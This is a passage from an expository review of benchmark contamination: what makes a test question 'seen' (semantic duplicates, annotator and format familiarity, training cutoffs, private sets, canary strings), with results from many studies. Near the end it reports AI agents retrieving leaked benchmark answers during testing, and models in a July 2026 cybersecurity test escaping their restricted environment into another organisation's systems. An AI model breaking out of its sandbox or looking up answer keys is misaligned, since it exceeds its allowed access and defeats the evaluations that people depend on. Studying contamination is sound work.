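The finding that all of MBPP has semantic duplicates depends heavily on what counts as the same problem. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues matched it with a training problem that asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the exercise becomes a case of the training problem. For the string 0010, the values are 1, 1, −1 and 1, and the largest sum is 2.

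Spiesberger and colleagues classify 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicate pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs as problems with the same algorithm but different statements. Only 9.9% and 19.3%, respectively, are rewordings in the same language. Some other pairs differ in programming language, such as a function for the volume of a sphere written in C instead of Python.

The judges' instructions were also looser than the formal definition. The final judge had to decide whether the training problem provided significant algorithmic insight needed for a major part of the test problem. A training problem can do that without being enough to solve the test problem, so the 76% figure for CodeForces includes some pairs of this kind.

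Much of this can reasonably be called legitimate learning. Many textbooks teach the method for finding the largest sum, but a programmer who has studied it still has to notice that it applies to the binary-string exercise. If knowing the algorithm made an exercise count as seen, anyone who had taken an introductory programming course would have seen most of MBPP, and hardly any beginner's exercise would be unseen for a model with broad training data.

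Competition problems support the opposite view. Much of their difficulty is in finding the right idea, and a contestant who has recently solved a problem with the same idea has a large advantage. A correct answer then shows that the contestant can recognise and apply the idea, but not that they could have found it. A problem that shares its algorithm with a training problem therefore counts as seen if the benchmark is meant to test finding the method, but not if it is meant to test using it.

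*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition of a duplicate. It compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the pretraining data of StarCoder, an open model for writing code. Two samples counted as duplicates if one was an exact copy of the other or if their code did the same thing with different names, syntax or implementation. Pairs that addressed similar tasks for different purposes were "related but not duplicates". Two people labelled each candidate pair, and a third settled disagreements.

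In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a language model similar instructions when they checked 1,535 training tasks against 12 benchmarks. A pair counted as contaminated if one task was a copy or minor paraphrase of the other, or if the two differed only in names. Shared tools, knowledge or ways of working did not count. The model reviewed 190 pairs and flagged none.

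The next table shows how these definitions apply to three pairs from Olmo 3's data. The verdicts in the second column come from Spiesberger and colleagues, while the others follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Test exercise and training item | Spiesberger and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of a sphere in Python; the same function in C | Duplicate | Duplicate | Probably a duplicate |
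| Check whether two lists share an element; list all the elements they share | Duplicate | Probably only related | Probably not a duplicate |
| Difference between 0s and 1s; largest sum of consecutive numbers | Duplicate | Only related | Not a duplicate |

Zhou and colleagues found duplicates for 4 of MBPP's 974 problems, or 0.4%, compared with 100% in Spiesberger and colleagues' study. The definition of a duplicate is only one reason for the gap, because the two studies also searched different training data. Olmo 3's training data includes many programming exercises written as questions and answers, while StarCoder's comes from public code repositories.

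Their search methods also differed. Zhou and colleagues found their candidates by text overlap, using the Jaccard similarity of the sets *A* and *B* of two-token runs in each text:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Human labellers saw a pair only if this score was above 0.7. Two programs with 100 different runs each would need to share at least 83 of them. A program that solved the same problem in its own way would rarely share that many, so the labellers would never have seen most of the semantic duplicates that Zhou and colleagues' definition allows. Zhou and colleagues also compared programs only within the same language, which excludes pairs like the sphere functions. Zou and colleagues chose their candidates by overlap in words and symbols too, so their result of zero has a similar weakness.

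## Does practice with the same task, format or writing style make a question seen?

Training data can have the same writer, layout or kind of task as a test item without sharing its content. In the MuSR experiments, for example, practice on similar stories probably explains why accuracy also rose on mysteries that had no duplicate in training.

### Questions by the same writer

Many benchmarks consist of questions written by a small group of paid workers, called annotators. If one annotator tends to make the correct option longer than the wrong ones, a model can learn that pattern from the training set and use it to answer questions in the test set.

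Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such effects in three datasets. OpenBookQA has 5,457 multiple-choice science questions written by 84 annotators, and CommonsenseQA has 11,096 multiple-choice questions written by 132 annotators. MNLI, a natural language inference (NLI) dataset, has 402,517 items written by 380 annotators. In all three, a few annotators wrote a large share of the items.

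The researchers gave the model BERT a code identifying each item's annotator. This raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. BERT could also learn to recognise prolific annotators from their writing alone, though it did this well only for CommonsenseQA and poorly for MNLI.

They then split each dataset so that no annotator contributed to both the training set and the test set. They trained the model on *S* \ *S*<sub>*Z*</sub> and tested it on *S*<sub>*Z*</sub>, where *S* is the whole dataset and *S*<sub>*Z*</sub> is the set of items by a group of annotators *Z*. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with a random split of the same size. Each range covers five splits.

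| Dataset | One prolific annotator held out | Five minor annotators held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The only consistent result was for OpenBookQA's minor annotators, where accuracy fell for all five groups. The size of the drop is uncertain because their test sets had only roughly 44 to 131 questions each.

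A new annotator's questions may simply be harder. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a prolific annotator's questions from the test set to the training set, and removed other training questions to keep its size constant. If the questions were inherently harder, this should have made little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five prolific annotators on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MNLI.

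Geva and colleagues attribute the rise to familiarity with each annotator's language. Some of it may come from repeated topics, since a person who writes hundreds of questions probably returns to the same subjects. Either way, a random split can overstate how well a model will handle questions from new people. The researchers recommend using different annotators for training and test sets. Testing on a dataset that wasn't used in training usually separates the annotators too, unless the same people wrote questions for both datasets.

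Familiarity with a type of text can help a model even when the text doesn't include answers. In Dubey's experiments, extra pretraining on unlabelled text raised average accuracy on 23 of the 25 classification tasks.

### Familiar instructions and formats

Instruction tuning teaches a model both tasks and particular ways of phrasing them. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, measured how much the phrasing matters. They asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for two benchmarks, MMLU and part of BIG-bench. They gave five models the same test questions with either these instructions or ones from the models' tuning data.

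Sun and colleagues report an average loss of over five points from new phrasings, but the overall losses in their results table range from 2.2 to 5.6 points, with a mean of 3.8. Losses also varied by task. Accuracy for Alpaca 7B, a small chatbot model, fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on questions with several possible categories, but no model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU. The researchers suggest that the MMLU losses were small because the students' instructions happened to resemble the familiar ones.

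Flan-T5, another of the models, did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction asked for the same form of answer, such as a choice between categories, so the model may have worked out the task from the question and used the instruction mainly as a cue for how to answer. The gap between familiar and new phrasings did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, though Sun and colleagues note that much larger models may be less sensitive to phrasing.

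An unfamiliar format can also hide an ability a model already has. IIRC is a benchmark whose questions require information from several passages. Hartill and colleagues gave their model the passages it needed, but it scored only 2.9 F1 on the 277 questions with numeric answers. After fine-tuning on IIRC, it scored 67.4. They concluded that the model could do the calculations once it had trained on sufficiently similar examples.

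The scoring rule required only that an answer contain the right number, so extra words don't explain the low score. But fine-tuning may have taught the model which calculations IIRC tends to require, as well as the format of its questions. The 64.5-point rise is therefore an upper limit on the effect of format.

Practice with the same form of question can also lower a score. Hartill and colleagues added training examples built from Musique, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts. On Musique questions that came with the right passages, the model scored 62.4 F1 without these training examples and 43.8 with them. Of 1,670 questions on which the model trained with them scored zero, it answered 716 with the exact answer to some Musique training question. For example, when asked for the spouse of "the Green performer", it gave the name that answered several training questions beginning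 "Who is the spouse of".

### A benchmark's colour code

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to test reasoning on problems that nobody can prepare for. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Models receive the grids as numbers. The organisers publish training puzzles that teach the format, but keep the official test puzzles private.

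When ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the ARC benchmark, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the correct colours for those numbers in ARC puzzles, but neither ARC nor colours appeared in the prompt. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a good deal of ARC data.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem "knowledge overfitting". A private test can prevent a model from memorising its answers, but the model may still benefit from large amounts of similar public material. ARC Prize believes this is helping models solve its puzzles, but can't say by how much or whether developers intended it. The colour names are evidence that the model knew the format, which the public puzzles exist to teach, but not that it had seen any of the private puzzles.

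### Examples of the task in pretraining

Li and Flanigan don't count a test as zero-shot if the model has trained on any examples of the task, even in pretraining. Outsiders can't search a closed model's pretraining data for such examples, so Li and Flanigan compared the date each dataset came out with the date each model's training data was collected. They tested 12 models, including five in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets from 2009 to 2023. In 136 of the 192 pairs of a model and a dataset, the dataset came out before the training data was collected, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards.

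For each pair of model and dataset, Li and Flanigan checked whether the model beat a baseline that always gives the dataset's most common label. Models did so significantly more often on datasets that predated their training data, in both zero-shot and few-shot tests. They then excluded five of the 56 pairs with newer datasets because the model could produce examples of the task when asked. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51 pairs.

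Newer datasets may be harder, so Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K's mathematics problems. Among the datasets they kept, release date was unrelated to the accuracy of fine-tuned models (*R*² = 0.001). Half of the 56 later pairs involve the four models with the oldest training data, and those models may have been weak at everything. But Li and Flanigan also compared each model's results on datasets released before and after its training data was collected, and the difference was still significant.

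Their result for two GPT-3 versions is harder to explain by general ability. Average performance rose from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones.

Li and Flanigan's other evidence is weaker. They asked the models to write training examples for each task. Text-davinci-001 did so for three of the 16 datasets and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 13. But the examples did not have to match real ones, so a capable model could have made them up from a general understanding of the task. They also compared Vicuna with LLaMA, the model it was built from. Vicuna, which had 33 NLI examples in its fine-tuning data, did 10.6% better than LLaMA on RTE but 23.2% worse on CB, another NLI benchmark.

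The dates also can't separate practice on a task from exposure to a particular dataset, because the training data may include an older dataset's own test items along with other examples of the task. NLI is an old task with many public examples, and one of the newer datasets, NLI4Wills, applies it to statements in legal wills. If general practice on the task were enough, the models should have done well on NLI4Wills too. Their poor results on newer datasets suggest that much of the advantage came from particular older datasets. Li and Flanigan reach a similar conclusion about the GPT-3 series, whose instruction tuning they describe as specific to certain earlier datasets.

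### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of an evaluation task into training. A developer might add question-answering examples to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers don't consider this malpractice, and they doubt that anyone could prevent it. They worry that a model with more of this training can look better than a more capable model with less of it.

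Their remedy is to give every model the same additional practice before the test. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all pretrained but with no declared fine-tuning. For MMLU, they fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, on about 600,000 mathematics problems. They then compared models trained before November 2023 with newer ones at equal pretraining compute (the amount of calculation used in pretraining).

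To estimate the gap, they fitted the equation

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*<sub>e</sub>) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute, *r* is the accuracy expected from guessing and *ε* is random noise. The constant *c*<sub>e</sub> marks the level of compute at which scores begin to rise above chance, and *α* sets how fast they rise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute.

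Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of some tests. In a "cloze" test, the model sees the question without the options, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists the options and the model picks one. The table gives the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and format | Gap without extra practice | Gap after the same practice |
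|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | Not given |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | Not given |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | Not given |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models' lead disappeared once every model was fine-tuned with the same practice. The older models gained far more from it, which suggests that the newer ones had already practised.

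Memorisation is unlikely to explain the newer models' lead. A model that had memorised the facts in the test items should have done better in both formats, but the newer models led only when they chose from listed options. Much of their advantage on MMLU therefore came from skill at multiple-choice tests, not greater knowledge.

The researchers also created such a lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned both groups on that data, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

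These results compare models with equal pretraining compute, so newer models may still be better to use. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B closely matches the much larger Llama 2 70B, which used similar pretraining compute but costs far more to run.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, to measure how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. Practice raised the average *τ* from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. They describe the adjusted scores as a measure of a model's potential after adaptation, but still consider ordinary scores useful for judging a model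 as it will be used.

### Practice without a training set

The adjustment depends on which practice data the evaluator chooses, and some benchmarks have no official training set. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

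Wang and Heckel therefore let models practise on the test questions without the answers. Their method uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, in two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format.
2. The model answers each test question several times and gets a reward when an answer matches its own most common one. The correct answers play no part.

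They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math 7B and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, these versions averaged about 27 points above the base model. Once all the models had the same practice, the gap almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers and kept its lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. Another explanation is possible, because the second stage is itself training and may have taught the base model some of the same skills. Also, the 27-point figure comes from other teams' papers, which may have used different test settings.

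A rule based on matching text would count every question in this procedure as seen. Wang and Heckel checked for memorisation by letting models practise on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves, so the gains did not depend on practising the specific test questions.

Other recent work on post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, also finds that models improve mainly on the kinds of tasks they practiced. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) fine-tuned small models to make decisions such as sorting a customer's message into a category. Its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 22.2% to 60.5% accuracy on Banking77, a benchmark of messages to a bank. *LLM-as-Jev* attributes this partly to learning the required format. Scores barely changed on MMLU and TriviaQA, which test knowledge and were not in the training mixture.

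Developers who check training data for test items don't necessarily count practice on similar tasks as contamination. The training tasks that Zou and colleagues checked involve using a computer's command line, as do the test tasks in Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks in their comparison. Their rule allowed this overlap.

### How many examples does a few-shot test use?

The worked examples in a few-shot prompt are also practice, and they can raise scores substantially. According to figures that Hartill and colleagues collected, Google's PaLM 540B scored 43.7 F1 on DROP with no examples and 70.8 with five. Five examples are unlikely to teach a model much arithmetic, so the gain probably came largely from learning what kind of answer was required.

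A few-shot score is supposed to come from a small, known number of examples, but *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) argues that many studies use more than they report. A researcher may put five examples in the prompt but choose the prompt's wording by testing several versions on hundreds of other labelled items. Those items could have served as training data, so they should count towards the total. If *D*<sub>train</sub> is the set of examples given to the model and *D*<sub>val</sub> is the set used to make choices such as the prompt's wording, the study has used |*D*<sub>train</sub>| + |*D*<sub>val</sub>| examples.

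Perez and colleagues call this "tuned" few-shot learning, as opposed to "true" few-shot learning, in which the researcher has only the few examples and must use them for every choice. To measure the difference, they tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on LAMA, a benchmark of facts such as where Dante was born. For each of 41 kinds of fact, they had about 12 possible prompts and five labelled examples.

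One of their methods for choosing a prompt was cross-validation. They put four of the five examples in the prompt, checked how much probability the model gave to the right answer for the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompts, which they identified using additional labelled items. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. It did no better with the largest GPT-3 model, for which it picked the best prompt in 21% of cases, compared with 9% for a random choice.

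Perez and colleagues call Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 results an example of tuned few-shot learning, because Brown's team tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve accuracy on validation data. This tuning doesn't make the test questions seen under any rule based on content, but it does mean the scores overstate what a user with only a handful of labelled examples could expect.

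### The case for practice

The usual reply to these concerns is that practice is the purpose of training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban this training, and it became a common way for athletes to prepare.

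This reply is convincing when the claim is that a finished model can do a certain kind of work. For example, a bank that needs its customers' messages sorted has no reason to prefer a model that has never practised sorting them. The test messages must still be new, and they should resemble the messages the bank receives. If the bank's customers write differently from the benchmark's annotators, or its prompts are worded differently from the benchmark's, the model may do worse than it did on the benchmark.

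A benchmark can also measure how well a system learns from practice. *GDPevo* (2026) tests whether AI agents improve at business tasks through experience, using five training tasks and five test tasks in each simulated business. The two sets had to be related but not too similar. If the training tasks demonstrated the exact test procedure, an agent could improve by reusing a template. If they had nothing in common with the test, an agent's failure to improve would not show that it could not learn.

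New questions alone don't support a claim that a model worked out a new kind of task from instructions, because a model that has practised the task may not need to. They also don't support a claim that one training method produces better reasoning than another. Unless both models have had comparable practice, the comparison may only reflect which developer prepared more for the test.

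## Is a question unseen if it was written after training or kept private?

Searching for copies, rewordings or similar practice material requires access to the training data, which most developers don't share. Evaluators without that access often use two simpler rules. They count a question as unseen if it is newer than the model's training cutoff (the date the developer stopped collecting training data) or if nobody has published it.

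### Questions newer than the model

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, applied the date rule to programming problems. They collected problems from contests on three websites (LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces) and recorded the date of each contest. Their paper covers 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. An evaluator tests a model only on problems that came out after its cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. To compare models *A* and *B*, with cutoffs *T*<sub>*A*</sub> and *T*<sub>*B*</sub>, the evaluator uses

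{*x* : *d*(*x*) > max(*T*<sub>*A*</sub>, *T*<sub>*B*</sub>)}

where *d*(*x*) is the date of item *x*.

Test questions lose their unseen status as newer models come out. The 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, was held on 6 and 12 February 2025. *USA* (2026), a study of how to train language agents, notes that using this edition reduces the risk of contamination for models whose training data ends before then. It doesn't reduce the risk for models with later cutoffs.

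Some benchmarks therefore replace their questions regularly. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, LiveBench draws its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. It replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set turns over in roughly six months. The first updates were somewhat slower. *LiveBench* (2024) reports that the first only added questions and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. At that rate, replacing the whole set would take between seven and eight months. For a model with a training cutoff three months ago, such a benchmark is partially seen, because many of its questions are older than the cutoff. Changing the questions also makes progress hard to track, since a higher score may only mean that the new questions are easier.

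In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on mathematics competitions, usually within a few hours or days of each competition. They check each problem's transcription by hand, run each model four times on every problem and average the results. Their leaderboard marks any model released after the competition. They think a company is unlikely to update a model between the competition and the test, because training takes much longer than a few days.

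The drawback of this speed is a small test. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for a model that solves half of them extends about 18 points either way.

### Does a drop after the cutoff show contamination?

Evaluators can also use dated questions to compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff, as Li and Flanigan did with whole datasets. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model's accuracy fell sharply on LeetCode problems from after August 2023, just before the model's release. GPT-4o's accuracy fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, around its stated cutoff, and they concluded that both models had probably trained on the older problems. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi et al., 2025) draws a similar but more tentative inference from falling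 scores on newer forum problems.

Newer problems may be harder. To allow for this, Balunovic and colleagues expected a model's score to fall from 2024 to 2025 by about as much as the scores of human contestants at a given rank. Many models still scored 10 to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40% higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition. This is better evidence of contamination than a raw drop in scores, though it assumes that the same changes make a problem harder for people and for models.

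In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models forecasting questions about events decided at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have trained on the outcomes, assuming the published cutoffs covered all of its training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by enough to fail the usual check for contamination. They attribute this drop to recency, because a model's training data is more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about later periods.

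They also proved that scores alone can't separate recency from contamination. Let *m* be a model's average error on questions from before the cutoff, *m*<sub>0</sub> the error it would have made without leaked answers, and *L* the reduction due to leakage. Then

*m* = *m*<sub>0</sub> − *L*

A test reveals only *m*. If errors range from 0 to 1, *L* could be anything from 0 to 1 − *m*, and adding more questions doesn't narrow that range.

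Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to get the missing information. The first looks for a sudden jump in error at a known cutoff, because ordinary knowledge should go out of date gradually while memorised answers stop at once. The second compares the tested model with another that is known to be clean for the period. If the tested model's error rises by 0.05 after its cutoff and the clean model's rises by 0.03 over the same period, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.02, provided both models' ordinary knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models whose scores had dropped. Their objection applies most strongly to questions about current events and less to programming puzzles, which depend much less on recent knowledge.

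Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem in *Test of Time*: contaminated material may produce no drop. They had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers on the preprint site arXiv, then tested eight models with different cutoffs. They also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of such papers. A separate test used Wikipedia descriptions of dated events, both in the original wording and reworded by a language model.

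| Questions | Change in accuracy after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|
| Papers, new questions by a language model | +2.2 on average |
| Paper abstracts, fill in the blank | −5.3 to −0.7 |
| Wikipedia events, original wording | −7.6 to −1.0 |
| Wikipedia events, reworded | −5.0 to +2.8 |

Rewording LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions also removed the clear drop in GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores on later problems. Zhang, Dev and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the before-and-after comparison, but for these two models it arguably supports the original diagnosis. Rewording should not remove a drop caused by harder problems, but it would remove the advantage of a model that had memorised the old problems' wording.

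Their results are a better argument against treating a steady score as proof that a benchmark is clean. They took 40 papers that were definitely in the training data of OLMo 2 7B and estimated which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. The model-written questions would count as unseen under a rule about wording, even though their source papers were in the training data.

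*InteractBench* (2026), a competitive-programming benchmark, tested six models on problems from after a series of cut-off years and found gradual changes, with no sudden drop. This makes it less likely that the models had memorised problems from one particular period, but it doesn't show that the problems were unseen.

### New questions with old content

A question can be newer than a model and still resemble something in its training data. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a web-searching agent, to look for earlier versions of competition problems. They found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions and 1 of the 30 HMMT 2025 questions.

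The closest match is for the first AIME problem, which is to find the sum of all bases *b* > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, those numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Someone asked on Quora in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, the number *b* + 7 must divide 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, so the AIME answer is 70. A model that had trained on a solution to the Quora question would only have to convert the notation and add two numbers.

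Balunovic and colleagues say that most of the matching problems were easy and did not affect their overall results. That is plausible for strong models, which would probably have solved them anyway. But eight problems are worth 27% of the AIME score, and the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model scored only 20% in total. Nobody has shown that the matching pages were in any model's training data.

*Benchmark Contamination*, an August 2026 taxonomy by Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, classifies contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it. Avoiding recent public questions doesn't help if the new ones were written from documents the model trained on. For example, a private benchmark in clinical genetics may draw on published case reports. A new question may also follow a familiar template, with only the names and numbers changed.

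A new question can also ask about an old event. A forecasting question written today about a 2023 recession is newer than most models, but its answer was known before most of them were trained. The date rule therefore has to use the date the answer became known. Even a vague memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its squared error would be (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If faint memories of news reports raise the forecast to 70%, halfway to the truth, the error falls to 0.09, a reduction three quarters as large as the one from knowing the answer.

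The cutoff may also be wrong. Zhang and Stadie treat published cutoffs as approximations. A developer may give the date when the pretraining data ends, then fine-tune the model on newer examples. Using the release date is safer, as long as the developer doesn't later update the model under the same name.

### Private questions and canary strings

Keeping questions private protects them even if a model's cutoff is unknown. SQuAD's designers, for example, kept its test set hidden. A private set can also help check a public benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a private set of questions modelled on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the private version.

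Outside researchers can't inspect private questions for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. Balunovic and colleagues also object that the owners of a private benchmark can give access to some companies and not others. Private questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of difficult questions written by experts, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors.

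A private question can stop being secret the first time someone tests a company's model on it, because the company receives a copy. People with permission to download a restricted dataset can also post copies of it. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that users had uploaded copies of HLE, including the answers, to Hugging Face without access restrictions.

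Designers who publish their questions can add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that some developers use to filter benchmarks out of training data. If a model can produce the string, it has probably trained on a file that contained it. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 30 developers' disclosures, describe several weaknesses. Many benchmarks have no canary string, and anyone who copies the questions can leave it out. The web pages that designers took the questions from never had one. A model can also learn the string from a page that discusses it but includes no test items, which causes a false alarm. The string keeps questions out of training data only if developers choose to filter for it.

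Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. Designers would run each question through a reference model and, instead of the text, release some of the numbers it computes internally: the "keys" and "values" it stores to refer back to earlier words, plus one late-stage representation of the last word. A model can continue from these numbers to produce an answer, but ordinary training needs the original words. Evaluators would convert the numbers to suit the model they are testing.

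The proposal requires that nobody can easily recover the question, and that the model responds almost as if it had been given the text. These requirements seem to conflict, because such a model might repeat the question on request. Errors in translation between models could also change the scores.

### Looking up answers during the test

A training cutoff doesn't keep a question unseen if the model can search the web. Han and colleagues use "search-time contamination" for cases where an agent's search returns clues from the benchmark itself. They tested three search agents from Perplexity and found that the agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark for about 3.4% of questions in HLE, 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2 to 4% in GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

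When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, blocking this one website lowers the overall HLE score by about 0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points. Restricting searches to pages from before each benchmark's release also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, which suggests that other pages had helped. But some of those pages may have contained legitimate information, and the date filter could miss pages with no recorded date.

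*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the wider web for leaked questions, using a sample of 513 from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. For 13.8% of them, the search returned both the correct answer and a substantial part of the question's text. This figure doesn't measure how often an agent would find or use that material.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do with such pages. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks and distinguished between links to benchmark-related sites, pages with only the question, and pages with both the question and its answer. The agent found answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on Indian medical entrance exams. On those questions, its accuracy rose from 19% just before it found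 the answer to 79% on the next step. Finding only the question did not consistently help.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a 149-question subset of HLE. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on the whole subset (24.8%) and its score on the questions for which no benchmark-related link appeared (20.8%). But they detected explicit answers for only three questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may exist because the questions with links were easier.

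They also tested three commercial agents on 100 questions from MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams.

| Agent | Opened a page with the question and answer | Score without web search | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 60% | 97% | 99% |
| Step | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Valyu | 0% | Not given | 87% |

Gemini's agent found the answers to most of the questions, but it scored so high without web access that searching could raise its score by only about 2 points. Valyu's result depended on the benchmark. Valyu appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, and its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

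Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents to search. This would also prevent a benchmark's difficulty from changing as people add, edit or remove web pages, a problem that Chen et al. (2026) describe.

An agent disconnected from the internet may still find answers. Angulo and colleagues point out that a programming test may include a project's version history, where an agent can find the fix it is supposed to write. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test broke out of their restricted environment and into another organisation's systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them access to an answer key. Because access to answers depends on the model and the test setup, a benchmark's designers can't guarantee in advance that its questions will remain unseen, and Angulo and colleagues argue that evaluators must check and report such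 access for each run.

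## Why do different definitions give different scores?

Evaluators may label test items as seen by date, by matching text or by what an agent looked up. They then usually recalculate the model's average score without those items. The model's answers stay the same, so any difference in score comes from which items are averaged.

Suppose group *i* makes up a share *w*<sub>*i*</sub> of a benchmark, and the model answers a fraction *a*<sub>*i*</sub> of that group correctly. The headline score is

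*S* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>

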